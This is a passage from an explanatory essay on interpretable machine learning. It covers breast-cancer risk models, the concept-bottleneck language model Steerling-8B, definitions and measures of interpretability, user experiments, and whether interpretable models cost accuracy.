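Tests that directly compare the two models on the same patients show that chance is unlikely to explain the gap in performance at any horizon, although Donnelly and colleagues call the performances similar and note that the confidence intervals overlap. The simpler model's true disadvantage may even be slightly larger, because the researchers had trained AsymMirai on other patients from the same Emory University collection, which gave it an advantage over Mirai, which was developed elsewhere.

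A loss of 0.05 matters in this field. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports that in a different group of women, Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard clinical model. If the same gap held at Emory, switching to AsymMirai would lose most of Mirai's advantage over Tyrer-Cuzick.

In return, the hospital gets the box. AsymMirai gave a high score to a 73-year-old woman who did not develop cancer, and the box suggested that this was because the technician had positioned her badly for one of the views. Mirai also overestimated her risk, placing her in the 84th percentile, but it produced only a number, so a radiologist would have had no explanation to question. Another woman's implant was missing from one image, which misled AsymMirai but not Mirai.

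The box also allowed an analysis that Mirai can't support. When the box stayed in roughly the same place from one screening to the next, AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92. That figure comes from 183 patients, and only five of the 549 women with such stable boxes developed cancer at all, so it would need a much larger study before anyone relied on it.

AsymMirai doesn't explain Mirai. Their scores have a correlation of about 0.7, so each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Where they disagree, the reasons for Mirai's score remain unknown. AsymMirai isn't fully transparent either. The box shows where the two sides differ most, but the measure of difference comes from Mirai's convolutional network, which nobody can interpret.

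AsymMirai also inherited that network's weaker performance for African American women. At three years, AsymMirai's AUC was 0.63 for African American women and 0.73 for white women, while Mirai's was 0.69 and 0.77. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the gap to Mirai's training data, less than 4% of which came from African American patients. A radiologist studying the boxes might never discover this gap, because it only shows up when someone compares error rates between groups.

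Other researchers have since adopted the idea. *Mammo-FM* (2025) rebuilds AsymMirai on a newer image network and trains it partly to reproduce Mirai's scores, while *VMRA-MaR* (2025) gives extra weight to a difference that stays in the same place over several screenings. Mirai itself is still in use. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, researchers ran it immediately after each mammogram and used the scores to decide which women to enrol.

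### Language models built to be interpretable

A language model writes by scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and choosing among those with high scores. In an ordinary model, a transformer turns the text into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and a final linear layer converts that list into scores. The linear layer is simple, but the numbers in the hidden state are not labeled with the concepts they represent.

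In August 2026, the developer Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters and a concept bottleneck just before the final layer. Madsen and colleagues require the hidden state to pass through this sum:

$$\text{hidden state}=\text{named concepts}+\text{unnamed concepts}+\text{remainder}$$

Each concept has its own fixed list of numbers, which the model multiplies by an estimate of how strongly the concept is present. Because the final layer is linear, the score for any token is exactly the sum of the contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. With invented numbers, the token "goal" might get 2.1 from "football", 0.6 from "news reporting", 1.4 from unnamed concepts and 0.3 from the remainder, for a total of 4.4. This is an additive model, except that the network estimates the variables itself. A user can also steer the text without retraining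 the model, for example by setting "football" to zero, which lowers the score for "goal" to 2.3.

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Guide Labs made one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the developers grouped its 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 concepts. Another network then labelled the training text. During training, one penalty pushes the model's estimates towards those labels, and another is meant to reduce how much the unnamed concepts repeat what the named ones contain. To limit leakage, the developers often replace the model's estimates with the labels, especially early on. This makes leakage less likely but still possible, because the model increasingly uses its own estimates later in training.

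Steerling-8B can trace a piece of its output in three ways, and they are not equally reliable:

- **To concepts.** The contributions are exact, because they are terms in the sum that produced the score.
- **To words in the prompt.** The method estimates how the score changes as a word goes from blank to its actual value. Steerling-8B learned to write by filling in blanked-out tokens, so a blank is a familiar input. For most language models it would be a strange one, and their response to it would be hard to interpret.
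- **To training text.** A search through about 11 billion passages returns those most similar to the output. Madsen and colleagues are clear that this measures similarity and not influence, so the top result may have had no effect on what the model wrote.

The exact sum is only as informative as the names in it. In a test of the names, nine people looked at lists of words typical of 100 concepts. In 55% of their responses they reported a clearly recognisable idea, and in 17% they judged the list incoherent. Eight people then rated how well different labels fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. On a scale from 1 to 5, machine-written labels averaged 3.98, labels written by people averaged 3.50, and the more plausible of two kinds of wrong label averaged 2.72. The machine's labels therefore describe the word lists well, but this doesn't establish that the variable called "football" inside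 Steerling-8B represents only football, which a user would need to know to trust the breakdown.

The developers measured how the constraint affected performance by training smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report a small loss in performance that stayed constant as scale increased, and say that larger models also predicted the named concepts more accurately. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap could come from the constraint, the shorter training or both. Guide Labs produced all these figures, as well as the ratings of its concept names. The most important independent check would be whether the concept names remain accurate on text unlike the training data.

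The concept layer holds only 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. It shows that the concept "football" raised the score for "goal", but not how the transformer identified football as the topic of the passage. That transformer is no easier to follow than any other. Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable."

Sparse networks put the constraint inside the transformer instead. Training forces most of the weights to zero, so that each unit receives input from only a few others. Unlike picking five pixels, this kind of sparsity lets the network use the whole input and limits only the connections between its steps. In principle, a person could then trace a prediction back through the units that produced it. But for the path to make sense, each unit on it also has to stand for something recognisable, and having few connections doesn't guarantee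 that.

General-purpose language models without constraints of this kind are black boxes in Rudin's sense, even when their weights are public. A model's written account of its reasoning doesn't change this, because it may not match the calculation behind the answer. Steerling-8B is partially interpretable, and much closer to a large network with a few understandable rules than to a scoring system. Guide Labs doesn't claim the model equals the best black boxes. According to the company's own figures, it performs somewhat worse than open models of the same size, and that comparison leaves out the much larger systems that most people use.

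## Whether interpretability forms a single scale, and how to measure it

A scoring system is easy to rank above Steerling-8B in interpretability, but an additive model with 60 curves is harder to compare with a decision tree that has hundreds of leaves. The additive model shows the effect of each variable, while the tree gives a short reason for each person's prediction. People who need different things from a model could reasonably disagree about which is better.

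### What there is to understand

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that interpretability is several ideas under one name. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) criticizes researchers for still often treating it as a single property.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A patient can do this with CHADS₂. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an explainable meaning. For example, one branch of a tree might represent all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method rather than the finished model. Statisticians can prove that fitting a linear model reaches a single solution, even for a dataset they haven't seen, but nobody can guarantee this for deep networks.

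Rudin and her collaborators would leave out algorithmic transparency because they hold that only the finished model's complexity matters. But a bank that automatically retrains its model every month has a reason to care about the training method, since the bank may start using each new model to reject applicants before anyone has read it.

Lipton used these distinctions to question the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with enough variables, or a deep enough tree, can be harder to follow than a compact network. If a person needs ten seconds for each multiplication, a network with five inputs, three hidden units and one output takes 18 multiplications, or three minutes. A linear model with 10,000 variables takes about 28 hours. The network is therefore easier to simulate, but the linear model is easier to understand part by part,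 because each weight describes the effect of one variable and the network's hidden units may not represent anything.

Even the weights in a linear model are easy to misread. Lipton points out that the weight for flu vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated, a model without those variables may associate vaccination with a higher risk of flu.

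*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats Lipton's ideas as nested levels, so that any model a person can simulate is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Simulatability would then be the highest level of interpretability. But a model can be simulatable without being decomposable, because the survey's definition of decomposability requires every input to be readily interpretable, and a person can multiply and add five numbers without knowing what any of them stands for.

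The answer also depends on how much of the model a person wants to understand. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) distinguishes understanding a whole model at once, understanding it module by module, and understanding a single prediction. A tree with 500 leaves contains 499 yes-or-no questions, far more than anyone can keep in mind. But if the tree is well balanced, the prediction for any one applicant depends on only about nine of them. She can check those answers in a few minutes, although an auditor may still have to read most of the tree.

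Different readers also prefer different forms. Lumadjeng and colleagues showed 36 people four versions of the same loan and fraud models: an equation, a sentence saying which variables point to high risk, a points card, and a tally of conditions. With each version, at least 92% of answers about the effect of a stated condition were correct. For practical use, the 14 people with a background in finance or risk chose the sentence 57% of the time and the points card or tally 29% of the time, while the 20 AI researchers chose the sentence 18% of the time and the points card or tally 72% of the time. The groups are small and these are only stated preferences, but the difference is a reason not to rely on AI researchers to judge what bankers will find readable.

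### Four models without an order

Imagine four models that a lender might use:

- a public decision tree with 500 leaves;
- a list of three rules that the lender keeps secret;
- a neural network with thousands of parameters whose predicted risk never falls as debt rises;
- a published formula that adds up five weighted variables, each with a meaningless code for a name.

Something close to the coded formula has occurred in practice. Lumadjeng and colleagues used a card-fraud dataset, among others, that contains anonymous statistical mixtures in place of the original variables. Their pruning procedure cut the formula for this dataset to three variables with almost no loss in performance. Anyone could compute the formula's result with a calculator without being able to say what its variables stood for.

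The table compares the four models on tasks that an applicant or the lender's staff might want to do without a computer program.

| | Public tree | Secret list | Monotone network | Coded formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant can work out her own prediction | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| An applicant can tell whether more debt could ever lower her risk | No | No | Yes | No |
| Staff can keep the whole model in mind | No | Yes | No | Yes |
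| Staff can explain what every part means | Yes | Yes | No | No |

One model is clearly more interpretable than another only if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. This is a partial order, which means that it can leave some pairs unranked. It leaves all six pairs in this table unranked, because each model in a pair does something that the other doesn't. Counting the yeses would give a ranking, but only by assuming that the four criteria matter equally, but an applicant, for example, gains little from the lender's staff being able to memorise the model.

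A partial order still ranks some models above others. If the lender published its three rules, applicants could work out their own predictions and see at once how debt entered the model. The published list would have four yeses and rank above all the others. Tools can change the answers too, since someone could answer the question about debt by running a short program to compare the tree's leaves.

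A spectrum is easier to defend within one field and for one purpose, which fits Rudin's view that no definition suits every field. A ward where nurses score patients without a computer can rank models by how much arithmetic each one takes. A lender that must give reasons for refusals can rank them by how short and accurate those reasons are, and would put the 500-leaf tree well above the coded formula. Models of the same type are also easier to rank. A list of 3 rules is easier to use for any purpose than a list of 30 built from similar conditions.

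Lipton concedes that, although what counts as a reasonable time to work through a model is subjective, human minds are so limited that the ambiguity "might only span several orders of magnitude". A model with a billion weights is too large for anyone to follow, even if people disagree about whether 10 rules or 100 are too many.

A ranking made for one setting can mislead in another. A court that used the nurses' criterion might accept the coded formula because it requires so little arithmetic, and a defendant would then have to contest a variable that has no name.

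### Measuring the model

The simplest measure of interpretability is size, such as the number of rules, leaves or non-zero weights. Many interpretability penalties use size because it is easy to compute and an algorithm can minimise it directly. However, it is a poor way to compare different types of model. A linear model with 50 variables has a tenth as many parts as a balanced 500-leaf tree, but it uses all 50 variables for every prediction, while the tree uses about nine questions. Lipton suggests that simulatability may therefore come in two versions, one based on the total size of a model and one on the work that a single prediction takes. Neither version accounts for whether the variables in a model are meaningful.

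Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, took a different approach and compared types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about them. They considered models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. Let $Q(C)$ be the problem of answering question *Q* about models of type *C*. Then type $C_1$ is strictly more interpretable than type $C_2$, with respect to that question, if

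$$Q(C_1)\in K_1,\qquad Q(C_2)\ \text{is hard for}\ K_2,\qquad K_1\subsetneq K_2$$

Here $K_1$ and $K_2$ are complexity classes, which group problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them can grow as the problems get larger. The symbol between them means that $K_2$ contains everything in $K_1$ and some harder problems. Researchers commonly assume that the classes differ in this way, but nobody has proved it.

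One question a refused applicant might ask is how few of her answers would have to change for the model to accept her. Suppose the model is this small tree:

1. Has she missed a payment? If yes, go to question 2. If no, go to question 3.
2. Does she have a guarantor? If yes, accept. If no, refuse.
3. Is her debt high? If yes, go to question 4. If no, accept.
4. Does she have a steady job? If yes, accept. If no, refuse.

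The applicant has missed a payment and has high debt, no guarantor and no steady job. A program can start at the bottom of the tree and find the fewest changes that would get her accepted from each question. At question 4 she needs one change, a steady job. At question 3 she also needs one, since she could either reduce her debt or get the job. At question 2 she needs one, a guarantor. At question 1 she can keep her answer and make one change at question 2, or change her answer and make another change at question 3, for a total of two. The first option takes fewer changes, so she should look for a guarantor. For a tree with 500 leaves, this method takes 499 such comparisons, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

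A network has no separate branches to work through. A program can try every combination of input changes, but with 60 yes-or-no inputs there are about 6 million combinations of up to five changes and about 93 billion of up to ten. Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for networks, so no known method is fast in every case, as is also true of finding an optimal decision tree.

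Their proof uses a puzzle called vertex cover. Suppose a museum wants to post guards at as few junctions as possible, so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. A network can represent this with one input per junction, set to 1 for a guard and 0 for none. For each corridor, one ReLU unit computes

$$\max(0,\;1-a-b)$$

where *a* and *b* are the inputs for its two ends. The result is 1 if the corridor is unguarded and 0 otherwise. The network's output is yes only if all these units add up to zero. Starting with no guards, the smallest change that turns a no into a yes is the smallest set of guards. A fast method for answering the applicant's question about any network would therefore also solve the museum's puzzle, for which nobody knows a fast method.

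This network is monotone in every input, because adding a guard can't make a watched corridor unwatched. So even when an applicant knows from a monotonicity constraint which way to change each answer, finding the fewest changes needed can still be hard.

Barceló and colleagues also studied two other questions. One is how to find the smallest set of facts that settles the prediction, whatever the other facts are. The other is how many ways of completing a partly filled-in form would lead to a yes.

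| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the prediction | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest set of facts that settles the prediction | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Number of completed forms that lead to a yes | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Questions about neural networks are never easier to answer than the same questions about trees or linear models, which agrees with the usual view. Whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question. To find the smallest set of facts that settles a linear model's decision, a program can rank an applicant's facts by how strongly they support the decision and take them from the top until the rest can't reverse it. No such shortcut is known for trees. Counting is hard for linear models with arbitrary weights but quick when the weights are small whole numbers, as in a scoring system.

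Using a finer measure and another unproven assumption, Barceló and colleagues also showed that finding the fewest changes is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. Other researchers have since extended this kind of analysis to models that combine many smaller ones (*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, 2025) and to additive models (*Additive Models Explained*, 2025).

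These results describe how much work a computer has to do, which can be very different from how much a person has to do. A 500-leaf tree counts as easy for two of the three questions, though nobody can keep it in mind. Replacing the names of five variables with codes doesn't change the results either, though it makes the model harder for a person to understand. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they acknowledge that their method considers only the worst case and depends on the choice of questions. Their method is more useful for practical decisions, such as which model a lender should use if it wants to tell every refused applicant the fewest changes she needs. The lender can guarantee a quick and correct answer with a tree, but not with an arbitrary network.

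### Asking people to rate models

Measures that involve people are less settled. According to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability or decomposability. Some researchers ask people to guess a model's output, then record how far off the guesses are. Others ask multiple-choice questions about the output, or ask how the output behaves as one variable changes.

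Asking people for a rating is easier. Textbooks often order types of model from most to least interpretable: linear regression, decision trees, support vector machines (which separate two groups of cases by the widest possible gap), ensembles such as random forests, and deep networks. *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) tested this order on 201 medical students. One hundred judged models that predict heart disease from 13 variables, and the other 101 judged models that detect brain tumours in MRI scans. The students saw a picture of how each model reached a prediction and rated the explanation on a seven-point scale.

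Single trees and random forests received the highest ratings. Linear regression, which textbooks put first, ranked in the middle with support vector machines, and deep networks came last. In a doctoral dissertation, Herm describes the result as three groups instead of a gradual decline. In an earlier paper with the same title, Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) had concluded that the trade-off between explainability and performance depends on the situation, so a ranking based on theory doesn't carry over from one application to another.

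The students' order should not replace the textbook order, because the students rated how good an explanation seemed, and a diagram can seem clear to someone who couldn't use it to predict anything. Each random forest contained 100 trees, so working through a forest by hand would mean answering hundreds of questions. Herm and colleagues suspect that forests did well because the students saw them as tree diagrams. Decision trees kept their lead over linear regression even on the brain scans, where a branch may test only the brightness of a pixel.

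### Simulating, following and correcting a model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on people's behaviour, with 3,800 online workers and hypotheses registered in advance. In the first, 1,250 people in the United States estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. A control group had no model, while the others had help from a linear model that used either two or eight variables. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the models gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so the groups with a model differed almost entirely in how it looked to them. Each person practised on ten apartments, then judged twelve new ones.

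Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the weights of a two-variable model were the best at guessing its predictions, as advocates of small, readable models would hope. But people who saw the weights of an eight-variable model were the worst, even compared with those who saw no weights. The analysis was unplanned, though the pattern was the same in their second experiment. A sum of eight terms fits on an index card, so Rudin's idea of a simple model may include models that are too complex for untrained people seeing them for the first time.

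Being able to simulate the model didn't lead people to use it better. For ordinary apartments, people given the readable two-variable model followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-variable black box, although they reported slightly more confidence in their model. Both groups would have made better estimates, on average, if they had copied their model's predictions.

The most awkward result for advocates of readable models is that people who could see the model's weights corrected one of its errors less than people who couldn't. The model's prediction for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. The difference in correction was about a fifth of a standard deviation, by a rough calculation from the reported test statistics. It was about a third in the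 second experiment, in which 750 new people saw prices closer to the national average. An apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms looks like a typing error, and helping people catch such errors is one of the main purposes of a readable model.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for every apartment before they saw the model, and seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage. In the fourth, 800 people judged some unusual apartments, and half of them saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was odd. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but there was no significant difference when the warning was shown. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had distracted people from the apartment. If so, a hospital or court could keep its readable model and ask staff to make their own judgment first.

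The participants were not estate agents, received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 with nothing extra for accuracy, and saw only one kind of model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also point out that they had used the weights themselves to see that the model overvalued bathrooms, and had designed the strange apartments to exploit this. Finding the flaw in a black box would have taken them much more work. The weights therefore helped the researchers find a fault when they studied the model, as an auditor would, but made its effects harder for users to notice when they judged one apartment after another, as a busy clerk would.

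### Newer experiments, and experts

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 online participants predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time, and could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. An additive model with six variables was available to help them. Its predictions were off by about 80 bikes on average, compared with typical demand of 190. About half of the participants saw the model's curves. Participants also differed in whether they could change its predictions freely, by up to 50 bikes, or not at all.

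People who could adjust the predictions by up to 50 bikes were more willing to use the model than those who couldn't. Seeing the curves increased willingness only slightly, and the increase could easily be due to chance. Only 180 participants had to choose whether to use the model, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants who saw the curves also made slightly smaller errors.

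Sixty-eight of the 280 participants beat the model, and all but one of them had access to its predictions. People can evidently improve on a model's predictions, as Rudin assumes, but the experiment gives little evidence that they need to see inside the model to do so.

Showing people more of a model doesn't guarantee that they learn more from it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants who saw the complete model before any other explanation did no better on the later comprehension tasks.

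Experts might do better than online workers, but there is little evidence on this. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a study in which 25 people, from novices to experts in machine learning, answered questions about two kinds of model. One was an ordinary additive model with pairwise terms, and the other was a new kind in which the curve for one variable can depend on whether other variables meet certain conditions. Among the 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert, accuracy in one comparison was 65.4% with the new model and 30.8% with the ordinary one. Accuracy with the ordinary model didn't rise with expertise. Thirteen people is a very small sample, and the researchers were testing their own method. Still, people who knew machine learning often misread an additive model with pairwise terms, a type that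 many analysts treat as fully readable.

Expertise in machine learning is also different from expertise in the decision being made. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports separate studies of experts and laypeople who worked with models that predict named concepts before giving a final prediction. Some participants could correct the concepts, as the radiologist did with the knee X-ray in the previous section. Seeing the concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's and improved accuracy. Correcting them did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and sometimes led people to trust the model too much. Laypeople improved most when they had a more accurate model.

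## Whether interpretability costs accuracy

In the apartment experiments, the weights of a readable model helped the researchers who audited it more than the people who used it. A hospital or lender would therefore want to know the drawbacks of such a model before switching to one, and many people assume that it would be less accurate. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, published a chart in which the most accurate methods were the hardest to explain. Rudin objects that the chart wasn't based on any data and that its axes have no units. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, wrote that nobody had yet formally studied the statistical cost of interpretability.

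### Four claims about accuracy

The dispute is hard to settle partly because people defend several different claims in similar words:

1. Interpretable models don't have to be less accurate than black boxes.
2. Averaged over many problems, they are just as accurate.
3. They are slightly less accurate, but by too little to matter in practice.
4. Over a whole project they lead to better predictions, because people who understand a model can find and fix faults in the data.

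A single good example is enough to prove that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate. Estimating the average loss of accuracy requires a fair sample of problems, and showing that the loss is too small to matter requires measuring it and judging how large a loss would matter. To show that interpretability improves accuracy over a whole project, researchers would have to compare projects, because running several algorithms on one fixed dataset leaves out the correction of data.

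Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off. This is the weakest of the four claims and the easiest to defend. She also makes a claim about whole projects, that what analysts learn from a readable model can outweigh the small differences between algorithms. Rudin and colleagues write that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff" over the full process of turning data into knowledge. That may be true, but if few people have compared whole projects, there isn't much evidence against a trade-off either.

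The same survey nevertheless states that there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. Sparsity is usually part of what makes a tabular model interpretable, so an analyst can't assume that a model short enough for an index card will be as accurate as one that fills a page.

### How a constraint changes the error

Dziugaite and colleagues avoid defining interpretability. They suppose that someone has already divided the candidate models into interpretable ones and the rest, by whatever standard suits the task, and ask what happens when an algorithm may choose only from the interpretable ones. If $\mathcal H$ is the full set, $\mathcal H_I$ is the interpretable part of it, and $R(h)$ is the chance that model *h* misclassifies a new case, then

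$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h)\;\le\;\min_{h\in\mathcal H_I}R(h)$$

Constraining a class of models can never lower the best achievable error, either on the training data or on new data, because every model that satisfies the constraint was already in the original class.

But an analyst can't see which model has the lowest error on new cases, so she picks the one with the lowest training error, which may be low partly by chance. The chosen model's error on new cases has two parts. Approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the set could achieve on new cases. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing with limited data, and it tends to be larger for larger sets. The table uses invented numbers.

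| Training cases | Models allowed | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | 20% | 6% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Interpretable only | 22% | 2% | 24% |
| 100,000 | All | 20% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| 100,000 | Interpretable only | 22% | 0.2% | 22.2% |

The same interpretability constraint improves predictions when data are scarce and worsens them when data are plentiful. Dziugaite and colleagues use this to explain why some studies find a trade-off and others find that interpretable models are more accurate.

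A standard formula gives a sense of how much the size of the set matters. With *N* candidate models and *n* training cases, there is at least a 95% chance that no candidate's training error differs from its error on new cases by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln 40}{2n}}$$

With 100 possible rules, there are about a million ordered lists of three. For 5,000 training cases, the limit is about 4 percentage points for these lists, about 8 points for the 3 × 10²⁶ scoring systems that 20 variables allow, and more than 400 points for a neural network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each. A limit above 100 points rules nothing out. Many such networks still predict well, but this formula can't guarantee it.

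The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues assumes that the training data don't affect which models count as interpretable, a condition that real projects can easily break. Rudin recommends that analysts look at a fitted model, discuss it with experts, change the constraints and fit it again. If they do this on the same cases each time, the final model may fit chance patterns that the formula doesn't allow for, so they need to set aside some cases for the final test.

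Constraints can also make an accurate model harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a problem in which finding a short logical formula that fits the data is intractable, but finding a longer one is not. An accurate simple model may therefore exist but be too hard to find. Rudin agrees that interpretable models often take more computing, expertise and analyst time. She considers this preferable to using a flawed model for a high-stakes decision, but a team that spends the same effort on both kinds of model may well find the black box more accurate.

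### Why accurate simple models might exist

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), interpretability and accuracy trade off when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Choosing an interpretable model then means leaving that set and losing accuracy. Rudin's main theoretical argument is that the set usually contains an interpretable model.

The argument takes its name from *Rashomon*, a 1950 film in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes. Leo Breiman borrowed the name for datasets that many different models fit about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class $\mathcal F$ as

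$$\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

where $\hat L$ is the training loss, $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest training loss, and θ is the chosen margin. If the best decision tree misclassifies 20% of training cases and θ is 0.01, every tree that misclassifies at most 21% is in the set.

Rudin argues that finite, noisy data leave many near-best models, which make different predictions, and that such a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. If both premises are true, accurate simple models should exist for many problems. Rudin suspects this happens often, but adds that the simple models may be hard to find.

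Semenova and colleagues support the second premise with two kinds of theorem. The simpler kind treats the simple models as a random draw from a larger set. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 models are near-best and that 526 of the 100,000 are drawn at random as the "simple" ones. There is then at least a 99% chance that the best simple model will have a training error close to the lowest error on new cases that any of the 100,000 could achieve. If only 0.1% of the models are near-best, the same guarantee requires 5,156 simple models.

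Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models aren't a random selection, and the shares of near-best models they measured are far below 1%. Among decision trees seven questions deep, even a "large" share was about one in 10³⁹. At that share, a random selection would need more than 10³⁹ simple models to have a good chance of including a near-best one. The share is probably so small because nearly all the trees counted are absurd. A full tree of that depth has 128 leaves, which can be labeled yes or no in about 3 × 10³⁸ ways. The shares may still be useful for comparing datasets. But if a short rule list is among the near-best models, it is probably because the list uses the most informative variables, with chance playing little part.

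The other kind of theorem relies on two conditions instead of luck. Every near-best model must have a simple model close to it, and models that are close together must have similar losses. If both conditions hold, a large enough Rashomon set contains several simple models. The proof is sound, but the first condition assumes much of what a sceptic would doubt. It is easy to satisfy with one variable, since a staircase of ten steps can stay within 0.05 of any curve that rises steadily from 0 to 1. It is much harder to satisfy with more variables. Semenova and colleagues cite a result that the error of a model made of *N* flat pieces shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$ when there are *d* variables. At that rate, halving the error with ten variables takes 1,024 times as many pieces, and a judge could not read a model with thousands of pieces.

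Because most of these conditions are hard to check, Semenova and colleagues also tested the argument's predictions by running five algorithms on 38 public datasets. The algorithms included logistic regression and CART, which produce simpler models, and random forests and boosted trees, which were the most flexible. On datasets with a relatively large share of near-best trees, all five algorithms had training accuracies within about five percentage points of each other and similar test accuracies. When the share was small, the accuracies were sometimes similar and sometimes widely different.

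This suggests that an analyst could start by running several standard algorithms, which takes little effort. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed.

However, five percentage points is a generous definition of "similar". The tests also set θ to 0.05, so a tree with 25% error would count as near-best when the best had 20%. The difference in accuracy between a black box and an interpretable model is often smaller than that but still large enough to matter. A tuned logistic regression or CART tree is simpler than a random forest, but it can have many more terms than a scoring system that a nurse could memorise.

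### What noise adds

Two people with identical records may have different futures because one of them finds a job after leaving prison. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that this kind of randomness in outcomes is what makes simple models competitive. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's losses more variable. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of cases, and a clerk then flips 20% of the recorded outcomes at random. The model is now wrong about 26% of them. The variance of a yes-or-no loss is the error rate multiplied by one minus the error rate, so it rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The researchers prove that this happens for several kinds of noise.
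2. When losses vary more, training error becomes a worse guide to error on new cases. Here they prove that an upper limit on the gap between the two rises with the variance. A higher limit allows a larger gap but doesn't guarantee one.
3. An analyst notices the gap during cross-validation and switches to a simpler class of models. This step describes what a sensible analyst would do, and the evidence for it is experimental. As the researchers added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower and shallower trees.
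4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class is near-best. The researchers prove this for full decision trees under certain assumptions, for example that the data include some variables too weak to produce a near-best tree by themselves. They also calculated the shares for 19 datasets, using trees and linear models, and found the same pattern.

In the last step, "near-best" compares each model with the best in its own class, so a class of one-question trees could have a high share of near-best models because they are all about equally bad. The comparison with complex models comes in the third step, where the analyst finds that the simpler class predicts held-out cases at least as well. The theory explains why analysts should often find this on noisy data, but they still have to check.

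In a more direct experiment, Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and found that the number of near-best trees of a fixed depth rose, on average, with the noise. They fairly describe the connection between noise and large Rashomon sets as "mostly supported by experiments". In their conclusion they go further and call it a "false premise" that black boxes are likely to be more accurate. Noise alone doesn't justify that claim, because more data can compensate for it. In the formula behind the second step, the main term halves when the number of cases quadruples, so a national lender with millions of noisy records could still gain from a complex model.

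### COMPAS against age and past offences

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Experts designed it from surveys and their own knowledge, so it isn't a machine-learning model. It has a questionnaire of more than 130 items, which may cover a person's social and economic circumstances, and its software licence is expensive. The three-rule CORELS list uses only age, past offences and sex, and is free.

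Rudin reports that COMPAS and the CORELS list had similar true and false positive rates and true and false negative rates on records from Broward County, Florida. Neither is very accurate. Even an AUC of 0.74, the highest in Northpointe's guide, means that about a quarter of pairs of one person who had the predicted outcome and one who did not are ranked in the wrong order.

The vendor, equivant, suspected that the researchers behind the two-question rival had tested it on their own training sample. Doing so would overstate any model's accuracy, but least for small models. With 5,000 training cases, the formula above limits the error in a three-rule list's reported accuracy to about four percentage points, and the actual error would usually be much smaller. An advantage of one or two points for either side could still disappear on new people.

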